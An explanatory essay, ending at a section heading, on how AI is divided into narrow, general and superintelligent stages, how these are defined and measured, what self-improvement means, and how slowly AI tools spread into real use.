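# From narrow AI to self-improving general and superior AI: the stages, the forecasts and the arguments

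## What narrow, general and superior AI mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks people do by thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or choosing a move in chess. Writers who forecast its development often divide it into stages. The first is narrow AI, made up of many separate systems that are each good at one kind of task. The second is general AI, a single system that can handle most of the mental work an ordinary person can. The third is superintelligence, which far outdoes people at nearly all of that work. In many accounts, the general system reaches this last stage by improving itself. *Exploring the Nuances of Designing (with/for) Artificial Intelligence* (2020), an article for designers, presents this sequence as the expected course of the field, but adds that many scientists believed machines would never get past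 the narrow stage.

The picture includes a claim about order, that narrow systems spread before general ones appear, and a claim about cause, that the later stages may come about partly by themselves, without anyone designing them. Nobody can test either claim without first settling what the terms mean, and their meanings are less clear than their wide use suggests.

The standard terms are narrow AI, general AI (or AGI, for artificial general intelligence) and superintelligence. The narrow stage is also, though rarely, called primary AI, and the self-improving system that overtakes people is sometimes called secondary AI or supreme AI. An overview on an Australian National University website, *Artificial Intelligence*, expands ASI as "Artificial Supreme Intelligence", but nearly everyone else uses it to mean artificial superintelligence.

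### Narrow AI

A narrow system does one task or a small family of tasks. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It could do nothing else, not even play draughts. AlphaZero, a later program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, is somewhat less narrow because it reached superhuman strength at chess, shogi and Go. *AI as IA* (2025) classes both programs as what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls domain-specific superintelligence, meaning a system that far surpasses people in one field but is useless outside it.

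"Narrow" describes the range of tasks a system can do, not how well it does them. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is narrow but superhuman at arithmetic. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but general, since people could ask them about almost anything. The staged picture of AI combines the two dimensions into a single scale, which causes some of its problems.

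### General AI, and the dispute over language models

The term AGI arose from dissatisfaction with what people were calling AI, according to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu about why so few people will call the newest models AGI. The founders of the field in the 1950s had hoped to reproduce the whole of human intelligence, but by 2000 people were calling chess programs and spam filters AI. Around 2001, a group of researchers wanted a title for a book about the original ambition, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". A few years later, the physicist Mark Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he had used the phrase in 1997, in a little-noticed article on military technology.

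In the plainest sense, a general AI performs at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is how *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Legg among its authors, defines it. Companies define it differently, and *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Vu Khan, 2026) compares three of their definitions. OpenAI's requires autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, Google's requires systems at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft describes AGI as commonly understood to mean matching people at all tasks. A system that did most desk work as well as an ordinary clerk might meet Google's definition but would fail the other two. None of the three definitions specifies which human to compare with, whether the best at each task, an average one, or someone picked at random.

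Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* takes this objection further, arguing that people differ so much at any given kind of mental work that no single human level exists. Intelligence also has many components, and a machine will be far above people on some and well below on others, a profile that researchers call jagged. The essay therefore reserves "full" AGI for a system that performs essentially every human cognitive task at or above the level of top experts, a standard no individual person meets. "AGI" can thus mean a machine about as capable as a typical person or one more capable than anyone alive, and this ambiguity seems to cause a good part of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived or is decades away. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now speak of AGI mean what he would call superintelligence.

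People disagree about whether present-day language models are still narrow or already general. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that in his personal view AGI was here, and Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker NVIDIA, said that it had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test. It compares Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed. On ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the testers' standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. The organisation behind the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

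Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, a researcher who used the term before it became fashionable, disagrees. He thinks a truly intelligent system would read far less than these models do and learn much more from it. His objection matches a definition by the AI researcher François Chollet, which Fletcher and Vu Khan also discuss. Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, because a developer can get a high score on known tasks with enough data and practice. In February 2026, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reported that most experts still classed existing AI as narrow.

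That last placement is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "narrow". If narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks, a model that writes programs, translates and solves mathematical problems is not narrow. The open question is whether such a model performs as well as a typical person across most of the range of tasks, including learning something new from little experience. Some researchers have replaced the three-way split with graded scales that score breadth and performance separately.

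### Superintelligence

Superintelligence remains hypothetical. Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made the word common, defined it as intellects that greatly outperform the best human minds across many very general domains. AI Myths' *superintelligence is coming soon* notes that, in his account, a system could do this by thinking faster, combining a large number of lesser intelligences, or thinking in a qualitatively better way.

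Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to beat large groups of experts, whereas Bostrom requires it to beat only the best minds. Their comparison group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists, about the size of a whole research field, who spend ten years on one problem with the technology and books of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better on virtually any problem, in a tenth of the time or less. The definition fixes the tools at 2010 because better tools make people more capable, so a comparison with "humans" would otherwise keep changing. In the extreme case, humans could match a superintelligence on any task by first building one and then asking it. The definition excludes AlphaGo, a superhuman Go program, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, because each excels in a single domain. It does allow one superintelligence to consist of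 millions of copies of a program working in parallel. However large the collective, the limits of physics and computation would still apply, and Genewein and colleagues state that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful.

### Searle's weak and strong AI

Many texts, including the 2020 article for designers, use "weak AI" to mean narrow AI and "strong AI" to mean general AI. The philosopher John Searle meant something different when he introduced the terms in his 1980 paper "Minds, Brains, and Programs". He used "strong AI" for the thesis that a computer with the right program would literally have a mind, and "weak AI" for the more modest thesis that computers can simulate thinking and be useful tools for studying it.

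Searle attacked the strong thesis with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rulebook for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. People outside pass in notes in Chinese and get back replies so good that they believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker, but the person inside understands none of it. A computer running a program also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

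Searle's Chinese room argument is not about ability, since it assumes that the room's replies are excellent. By his definitions, a superintelligence with no inner life would be weak AI, and a mediocre chess program with a mind would be strong AI. Bostrom sets consciousness aside on similar grounds in a passage that *AI as IA* quotes. He allows that it may matter a great deal for moral questions, but his subject is the causes and consequences of superintelligence.

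### What counts as self-improvement

Plenty of ordinary software already changes itself, so "self-improving AI" needs a careful definition. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three levels.

The lowest level is self-modification. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code each time they spread so that security software will not recognise them, but the new code does exactly what the old code did.

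Weak self-improvement means getting better within a fixed method. Yampolskiy's example is the genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate solutions, scores them, and breeds the next batch from the best. Another example is AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* recounts that it used no records of human games, played itself millions of times, and within days could defeat the versions of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's best players. It got better at Go, but its learning procedure stayed as DeepMind's engineers had written it. Gains of this sort usually shrink with each round. Yampolskiy describes applying a program that speeds up other programs to its own code. The first pass might yield a 20% gain, the second 3%, and after a few more passes there would be none.

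Strong self-improvement, also called recursive self-improvement, requires each version of a system to be better than the last at producing the next one. The process may replace the original method altogether, more than once. Adding resources alone does not qualify, because a system that buys more memory runs better but is no better at improving itself. A system that engineers a faster kind of memory might qualify. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

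In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software at the strong level. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) applied his levels to current systems and placed virtually all of them at the weak level. In a technique called Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the gains flatten out after a few rounds. More ambitious systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrite the code around the model, but still depend on tests that people devised to tell which changes are improvements.

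In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system's ability to design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, a point the company says it has not reached. This definition depends on whether people are still needed, while Yampolskiy's depends on whether the ability to improve keeps growing. A system that built a slightly better successor unaided and then stalled would meet only Anthropic's criterion. A laboratory full of people might meet only Yampolskiy's if it sped up year after year because its tools kept getting better at research.

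### Three senses of "arising by itself"

No one expects a general system to appear unless people have bought the computers and started the programs. Those who say one might arise by itself mean at least three different things.

One explanation for breadth in AI is that developers train a model on a single task and get abilities they did not plan. Predicting the next word of a text well takes grammar and a good deal of knowledge about the world, and Agüera y Arcas suggests that a machine which masters language gains a much wider capacity. In people the connection is looser, since some patients with brain damage lose their language but can still do mathematics or play chess. The explanation also fits early language models better than the newest ones. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a second stage of training, after next-word prediction, that teaches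 models to solve science problems and write code. Some of their breadth is therefore deliberate, although this training may also produce skills that developers did not aim for.

General ability might also emerge from many interacting systems, none of them general. Engineers often combine narrow systems deliberately; the 2020 article for designers described Tesla's driving software as several narrow AIs working in coordination. The stronger idea is that general ability could emerge from a combination nobody designed as a whole. Eric Drexler's "comprehensive AI services", set out in a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, comes close to this. Drexler pictures a growing collection of services that together cover more and more human tasks, including developing new services. The collection improves without a single self-improving machine at its centre.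 Genewein and colleagues also discuss large collectives of AI systems, but as a route from general AI to superintelligence. Their collectives start with general systems, so their proposal is not evidence that narrow ones would be enough.

The remaining sense is AI's own work on designing the next AI system. Yampolskiy separates a direct form, in which the system makes all the changes itself, from an indirect one, in which people and AI make them together. In 2015 he declined to call the indirect form self-improvement, because the people involved stayed the same. Since then, people have been handing over tasks to AI. By Anthropic's account, its staff wrote all the code in 2021, began using short snippets from chatbots in 2023, and by mid-2026 had agents that ran code and passed hours of work to other agents. This route can also draw on the other two, since a model may have learned to do research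 by training on text and may work as one of many.

### AI in December 2026

In December 2026 the leading models are too broad to be called narrow, whether they are general depends on the definition, and no system comes near superintelligence as DeepMind defines it. AI does a growing share of the work on its own successors. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's own figure. In November, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported an estimate by the independent evaluator METR that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain due to AI's help. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence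 METR found most informative. On 4 December Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was still describing recursive self-improvement without human oversight as something to avoid.

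## How the stages are measured, and whether they come in order

Whether the models of 2026 have reached the general stage depends on the definition. Several groups have tried to make the definitions testable, and their measures differ mainly in how they treat a system that is very strong in one area and weak in another.

### A grid of performance and breadth

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) proposed the best-known measure, "Levels of AGI", a grid that rates how well a system performs separately from how broad it is. From Level 2 upwards, the grid compares systems only with adults who have the relevant skill, so it judges a system's written English against that of fluent, literate people. A "general" system can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

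| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and Llama 2, as of 2023 |
| 2, Competent | at least the median skilled adult | Siri, IBM's Watson | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
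| 5, Superhuman | better than every person | Stockfish, AlphaZero, AlphaFold | none yet (superintelligence) |

A chess engine such as Stockfish belongs at Level 5 in the narrow column. So does AlphaFold, because it does its one task better than the world's top scientists. Deep Blue is at Level 4, even though it beat Kasparov.

A language model is harder to place because its level varies by task. In 2023 Morris and colleagues judged the leading models competent at short essays and simple code, but only emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. A system's overall rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so those models were rated "Emerging AGI". The paper's September 2025 revision still listed Level 2, "Competent AGI", as not achieved.

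Mathematics was one of the weaknesses of models in 2023, but they now settle open problems in it. A leading model of December 2026 plainly belongs in the general column, and it is hard to see how it could rank below the median skilled adult on written work. But there is no list of tasks for judging whether it has reached Level 2 overall. Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark and don't specify what share of tasks a system must pass, though they guess that it would be very high but below 100%. They also suggest ruling a system out by finding tasks that people can typically do and it cannot. A system with many strengths and a few serious weaknesses could pass the required share of tasks and still be ruled out this way.

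The grid's division into narrow and general columns has also drawn criticism. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) objects to treating generality as a choice between the two, and proposes five levels based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied those tasks are. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the grid with making breadth explicit, but points out that the choice of benchmarks, the certification and any future revision all remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it.

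### The Legg-Hutter measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had earlier proposed a measure that does not mention people at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers those actions with new observations and a reward, a number for how well the agent is doing. Chess fits this description, and so does guessing coin tosses for money. The formula is:

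Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

Here Υ(π), the intelligence of agent π, is the sum of the agent's expected rewards in every environment in E, with simpler environments given more weight. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, a total that never exceeds 1. E contains every environment of this kind that a computer could in principle simulate. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about a millionth.

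The environments must be weighted, because there are infinitely many and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter weight them by simplicity because they regard following Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, as part of intelligence.

Deep Blue does badly on this measure. Its expected reward at chess is very high, but chess has a tiny weight because it takes many bits to describe, and Deep Blue gets little reward in other environments. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations.

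Intelligence is a continuum under this measure because each environment adds a small amount to the total, so an agent that gets slightly better at anything scores slightly higher. No value of Υ marks a change of kind, and human level would just be whatever score people got. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward given everything it has observed.

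Nobody can calculate a real system's score on this scale, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on estimating the score and conceded that building a practical test was not straightforward. K also depends somewhat on the programming language used to describe the environments. Legg and Hutter expect the difference to be a small constant number of bits, but each bit changes an environment's weight by a factor of two. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection is serious because different weights could reverse the ranking of two agents with different strengths.

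### DeepMind's definitions of 2026

Genewein and colleagues, who include both Legg and Hutter, cite the continuum as a reason not to draw exact lines. Their AGI corresponds to "Competent AGI" on the grid. Their definition of superintelligence is much stricter than the grid's, because it requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of coordinated experts and not just every individual person. Although both definitions come from DeepMind, a system that beat any single person at everything but lost to a well-run research field would meet only the grid's.

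They don't name the range between AGI and superintelligence. A system that only matched human experts in every area would fall in that range, although they grant that it would arguably already be a form of superintelligence. They also considered a stricter test, under which a system counts as superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it no longer improves the results. They decided against it, partly because it could be much harder to meet and partly because readers might conclude that people had become obsolete.

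A remark in their definition of AGI casts doubt on the idea that the stages come in a neat order. They write that models already exceed people in many respects without being general enough to count as AGI, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

### Scoring the components

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) went further than the grid by producing scores. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It bases its list of abilities on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human cognition behind most modern intelligence tests. The list has ten components, each worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

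| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The zero for storage means that neither model could retain new information from experience. The full mark for mathematics means that GPT-5 covered what a well-educated adult might know, and the scale does not measure ability beyond that. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still listed only these two models, so the current generation has no official score.

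A plain average also lets a strong component make up for a missing one. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) recalculated the totals with a family of averages that penalize imbalance increasingly heavily. By his figures, GPT-5 scored 58% on the ordinary average, 16% on the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them, and 0% on the harmonic mean, which penalizes imbalance even more. Averaged over the whole range, its score was 24%. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced the zero with a very small number, and the 16% depends heavily on which number he chose.

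His general point still holds. Raising memory storage from 0 to 30% of the human standard would add three points to the ordinary average, but much more to the score that penalises imbalance. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) also uses a geometric mean to lower the scores of unbalanced systems. Its ten axes include planning, tool use and self-revision.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer DeepMind proposal, divides cognition into ten faculties, from perception to social cognition. For each faculty, it would report where a system falls among a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, without combining the results into a total. Burnell and colleagues suspect that a system with a serious weakness in even one faculty will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. The profile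 is still mostly a plan, because good tests are scarce for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Many of the good tests that do exist are public, so the answers may be in models' training data.

### The case against a single scale

All these scores assume that it makes sense to call one system more intelligent than another overall. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) deny that it generally does.

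They first object that the human benchmark shifts, because people stop counting a skill such as chess as a mark of intelligence once machines have it. The benchmark is also vague. If someone listed all the types of mental task, gave each a weight, and calculated that a system had an intelligence of 3.56, someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different number. Finally, the benchmark favours humans, who find language easy and long arithmetic hard, and so naturally treat language as more important.

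Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is a single underlying ability for a scale to measure. Fourati notes that people who do well in one broad ability tend to do well in the others, which gives an overall score some meaning. Machines need not follow the same pattern. Language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, but that alone doesn't show that they can cope with most of what people do.

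Chilson and Schwitzgebel use the term "strange intelligence" for a mixture of superhuman and subhuman ability, which can occur even within a single field. They build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's "savant systems", which are far ahead of people in some areas and far behind in others. Schneider puts today's chatbots in this group and remarks that they would have to be made worse at some things before they resembled a normal person. Anyone who expects a machine that behaves just like us to appear as a warning before superintelligence might therefore wait too long. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would drop the scheme of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence altogether.

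Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, had made a similar objection in his 2017 essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI". He argued that intelligence has many dimensions, and that a squirrel that remembers where it buried thousands of nuts beats people on one of them. In his view, animals and people can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.

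Kelly's examples show only that some minds cannot be ranked. If one system is at least as good as another at everything and better at some things, it ranks higher however the tasks are weighted. In the scores above, GPT-5 beats GPT-4 on seven of the ten components and matches it on the other three. The average doubled, though the profile stayed badly uneven. No change of weights would reverse this ranking, but a different list of components might. The same reasoning applies to superintelligence, since a machine that outdid people on every one of Kelly's dimensions would be smarter than people under any weighting.

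The objection is much stronger when a model is compared with a person, because each does better on some components and which one is ahead overall depends on the weights. The claim that a model is as intelligent as a human therefore mostly reflects how someone chose the weights, although the claim that this year's model is more capable than last year's can be solid.

### Uneven ability in 2026

The gap between AI's best and worst abilities has become very wide. Genewein and colleagues list results from 2026, including a proof that a solution to a version of the Navier-Stokes equations of fluid flow breaks down in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. Specialists had failed for years to solve problems like these.

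*An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao et al., July 2026) tested leading models on 85 picture puzzles that require looking back at an image several times. In one, the viewer has to follow a tangled rope and read off the labels along it. In another, the viewer has to count the patches of cloth that match a template. Three people averaged 96.1%. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6% overall and zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of puzzle. Claude Fable 5, which topped most leaderboards for reasoning and coding at the time, scored 3.5%. Coding agents that could write and run their own image-analysis programs scored between 24.7% and 50.6%.

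The test is limited because it has only five puzzles of each kind, its designers chose tasks that cannot be solved at a glance, and the models tested are no longer the newest. No one has shown that the systems behind the proofs would fail it. But Fable 5 alone shows that excellent reasoning can coexist with very poor visual tracking.

Weaknesses of this kind can also disappear fast. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles, people succeeded in 62% of recorded attempts, while the leading systems scored under 5% at its release in 2025. GPT-5.5 later reached 85%. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported that every model scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra was above 60%. What AI cannot do now is therefore a poor guide to what it will be unable to do next year.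 Weaknesses in physical work seem more persistent. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 12% success rate for robots on real household tasks, although most definitions of AGI leave such tasks out.

The cause of the unevenness is less clear. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) traces part of it to missing metacognition. A person who keeps failing usually tries something else, but in the paper's example, a model repeatedly failed at a chess endgame problem. It could have written a few lines of code to check its answers with a chess library it had already loaded.

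Uneven performance also makes a capable system hard to use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes how a model can answer one question correctly and then confidently get a similar-looking one wrong. It cites an experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks but made it worse on others that seemed similar. Users therefore can't tell from a model's good average performance whether it will help with a particular task.

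### What is left of the word "stage"

Part of the sequence is true by definition. If general AI means outperforming typical people on most tasks, and superintelligence means outperforming the best people on nearly all of them, superintelligence cannot come first, because an AI that outperforms the best person at a task also outperforms the typical person. We therefore learn nothing about how AI develops from the order of those two stages.

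The definitions leave open the order in which AI masters different tasks, and it became superhuman in some fields decades before reaching ordinary competence in others. A machine beat the world's best chess player in 1997, but in July 2026 leading models still could not trace a rope as well as an ordinary person. By DeepMind's own account, AI will already be superhuman in some fields when the first AGI arrives.

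The middle stage might also be very short. If a system has to be competent at everything to count as general, it won't qualify until its slowest-developing skills reach that level, and by then most of its other skills may be far beyond any person's. The strictest definitions require top-expert performance at essentially every task, which leaves hardly any gap between general AI and a machine that outperforms each individual person. Under DeepMind's definition the gap could still be long, since outperforming a whole research field is much harder than outperforming its best member.

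Chilson and Schwitzgebel propose dropping the labels, which goes further than their argument requires. "General AI" can still name a threshold if whoever uses the term specifies which tasks count, how many of them a system must pass, and which people it is compared with. The term is less useful as the name of a period in which machines are roughly like us, because there may never be such a period.

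For many practical questions, the order in which AI systems gain particular skills matters more than the date they reach any stage. Morris and colleagues give the example of a system that becomes very good at chemical engineering before it is any good at ethical reasoning. The order also matters for self-improvement. To speed up AI research, a system needs to be good at that research but may not need to be good at following a rope through a tangle, so the feedback loop that is supposed to carry general AI to superintelligence could start before general AI exists.

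## How fast narrow systems spread, and what forecasters expected

An AI system can have a skill for years before many people use it. The staged view holds that narrow systems will spread through the economy before a general one appears, so it is partly a claim about how quickly people adopt new tools. Forecasters have often predicted what a machine would be able to do and assumed that people would then use it.

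### From the laboratory to ordinary work

Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first working version to ordinary use. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, break it into steps in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Researchers first invent a method, such as the large language model. A company then builds a product on it, perhaps a code editor that suggests the next lines. People and firms decide whether to adopt the product. The last step, usually the slowest, is to reorganise their work around it, which can mean new jobs, new training and sometimes new laws.

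Progress at one step is weak evidence of progress at the next. Narayanan's slides on the same argument, *AI as Normal Technology*, match each step with a different measurement. Benchmarks measure methods, trials with working professionals show whether a product helps, surveys count adopters, and economic statistics show reorganisation. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but this is weak evidence that it helps lawyers, because their daily work is different from answering exam questions.

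Electricity is the usual example of a slow last step. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that the productivity gains from electric power appeared nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station. Factory owners who electrified their existing buildings gained little. The large gains came when they laid out factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to work out these changes by experiment, one industry at a time.

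Using a system also helps developers improve it, because they learn from what goes wrong. AlphaZero went through this process in hours by playing chess against itself. Driverless cars needed more than two decades, because nobody could safely put a much larger fleet on the road until a smaller one had proved safe.

### The logistic curve

The share of people using a new technology often follows an S-shaped path, slow at first, then steep, then slow again. The simplest formula for such a path is the logistic curve:

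p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here p is the share of eventual users who have adopted the technology by time t, t₀ is the time when half of them have, and k is the growth rate. The curve follows from assuming that the share rises at a rate of k × p × (1 − p) per year. People hear about a tool from those who already use it, so growth depends on p. Only people who don't yet use it can adopt it, so growth also depends on 1 − p.

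Suppose k is 0.5 a year. When 10% of eventual users have the technology, the share is rising by 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.5 percentage points a year. At 50% it is rising by 12.5 points a year, and at 90% by 4.5 points again. The time from 10% to 90% is easiest to calculate from the odds, p/(1 − p), which grow by the same factor every year. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% and 9 to 1 at 90%, an 81-fold increase that takes ln(81)/0.5, or about 8.8 years. Getting from 1% to 10% takes 4.8 years, during which the technology may well look like a failure.

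The formula is a weak forecasting tool early on, because nobody yet knows how many users a product will eventually have. While only 1% of firms have a product, its adoption curve looks nearly the same whether it will stop at 10% of firms or reach all of them. The growth rate can also change midway, for example if a better version comes out or the product is banned. Someone who uses a tool for five minutes a week counts the same on the curve as someone who uses it all day.

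### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

The first commercial boom in AI came from expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford wrote in the 1970s, recommended treatments for serious infections. In a blind comparison, outside experts rated its advice at least as highly as that of Stanford's own specialists, yet no hospital made it part of routine care. XCON, by contrast, went to work in 1980 at the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, where it determined which components belonged in each customer's order and saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

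In 1982 Japan's government began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that would reason over large stores of knowledge, hold conversations and translate between languages. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans that Japan might dominate computing. The project built parallel machines that ran logic programs, but when it ended in 1992 its goals for conversation and translation were still far off. By then, ordinary workstations had become fast and cheap, and few companies wanted the special hardware.

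Expert systems had stalled by then too. To build one, engineers had to interview specialists and write down their rules, and they had to repeat most of that work for each new application. Large rule sets were hard to maintain and failed on cases their authors hadn't foreseen. A success like XCON therefore did little to make the next system cheaper to build, which made it hard for their use to grow quickly.

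### Driverless cars

In the 2010s, some carmakers set bold deadlines for self-driving cars and missed them. Nissan said in 2013 that it would have self-driving cars on sale by 2020. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

Driverless taxis arrived later and in fewer places than predicted. By November 2026 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was giving more than half a million rides a week by its own count (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). It operated in 13 areas of the United States and had offered freeway rides in five of them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

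Progress on freeways has been uneven. Waymo began offering freeway rides to passengers in California in November 2025, after years of testing. It paused them nationwide in May 2026 because cars had been entering construction zones, and brought them back gradually from late July. On 5 November three Waymos drove into a construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped its driverless freeway rides everywhere. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents, and its cars kept running on city streets.

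Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, through June 2026, found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that such totals are hard to interpret because the cars and software keep changing. He also pointed out that remote staff still step in when the cars run into trouble. He thinks robotaxis will have to be orders of magnitude safer than people to expand. If he is right, a forecaster could have correctly predicted the year cars would drive as safely as people and still been wrong by years about when most people would ride in them.

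### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years.

Radiologists have not disappeared. Narayanan shows projections in which the profession keeps growing for decades, and says this doesn't seem to be because of any identified skill that AI lacks. He suggests that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks. A program that can read a scan can't necessarily do the rest of a radiologist's work or take responsibility for it.

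A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested a narrow system on one of those tasks. The program scored each mammogram for risk. Normally one radiologist then read the lower-risk images and two read the higher-risk ones, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every image. In the interim results, AI reduced reading work by 44%. The full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, showed that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, though that difference may be due to chance.

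The trial compared radiologists who used a program with radiologists who didn't, so it can't establish whether the program alone would outperform either group, but it shows that a hospital can gain a great deal from AI while a doctor still reads every image. Hinton had reasonable grounds for expecting machines to read scans well, but he was wrong to assume that this would lead so directly to job losses.

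### The 47 per cent

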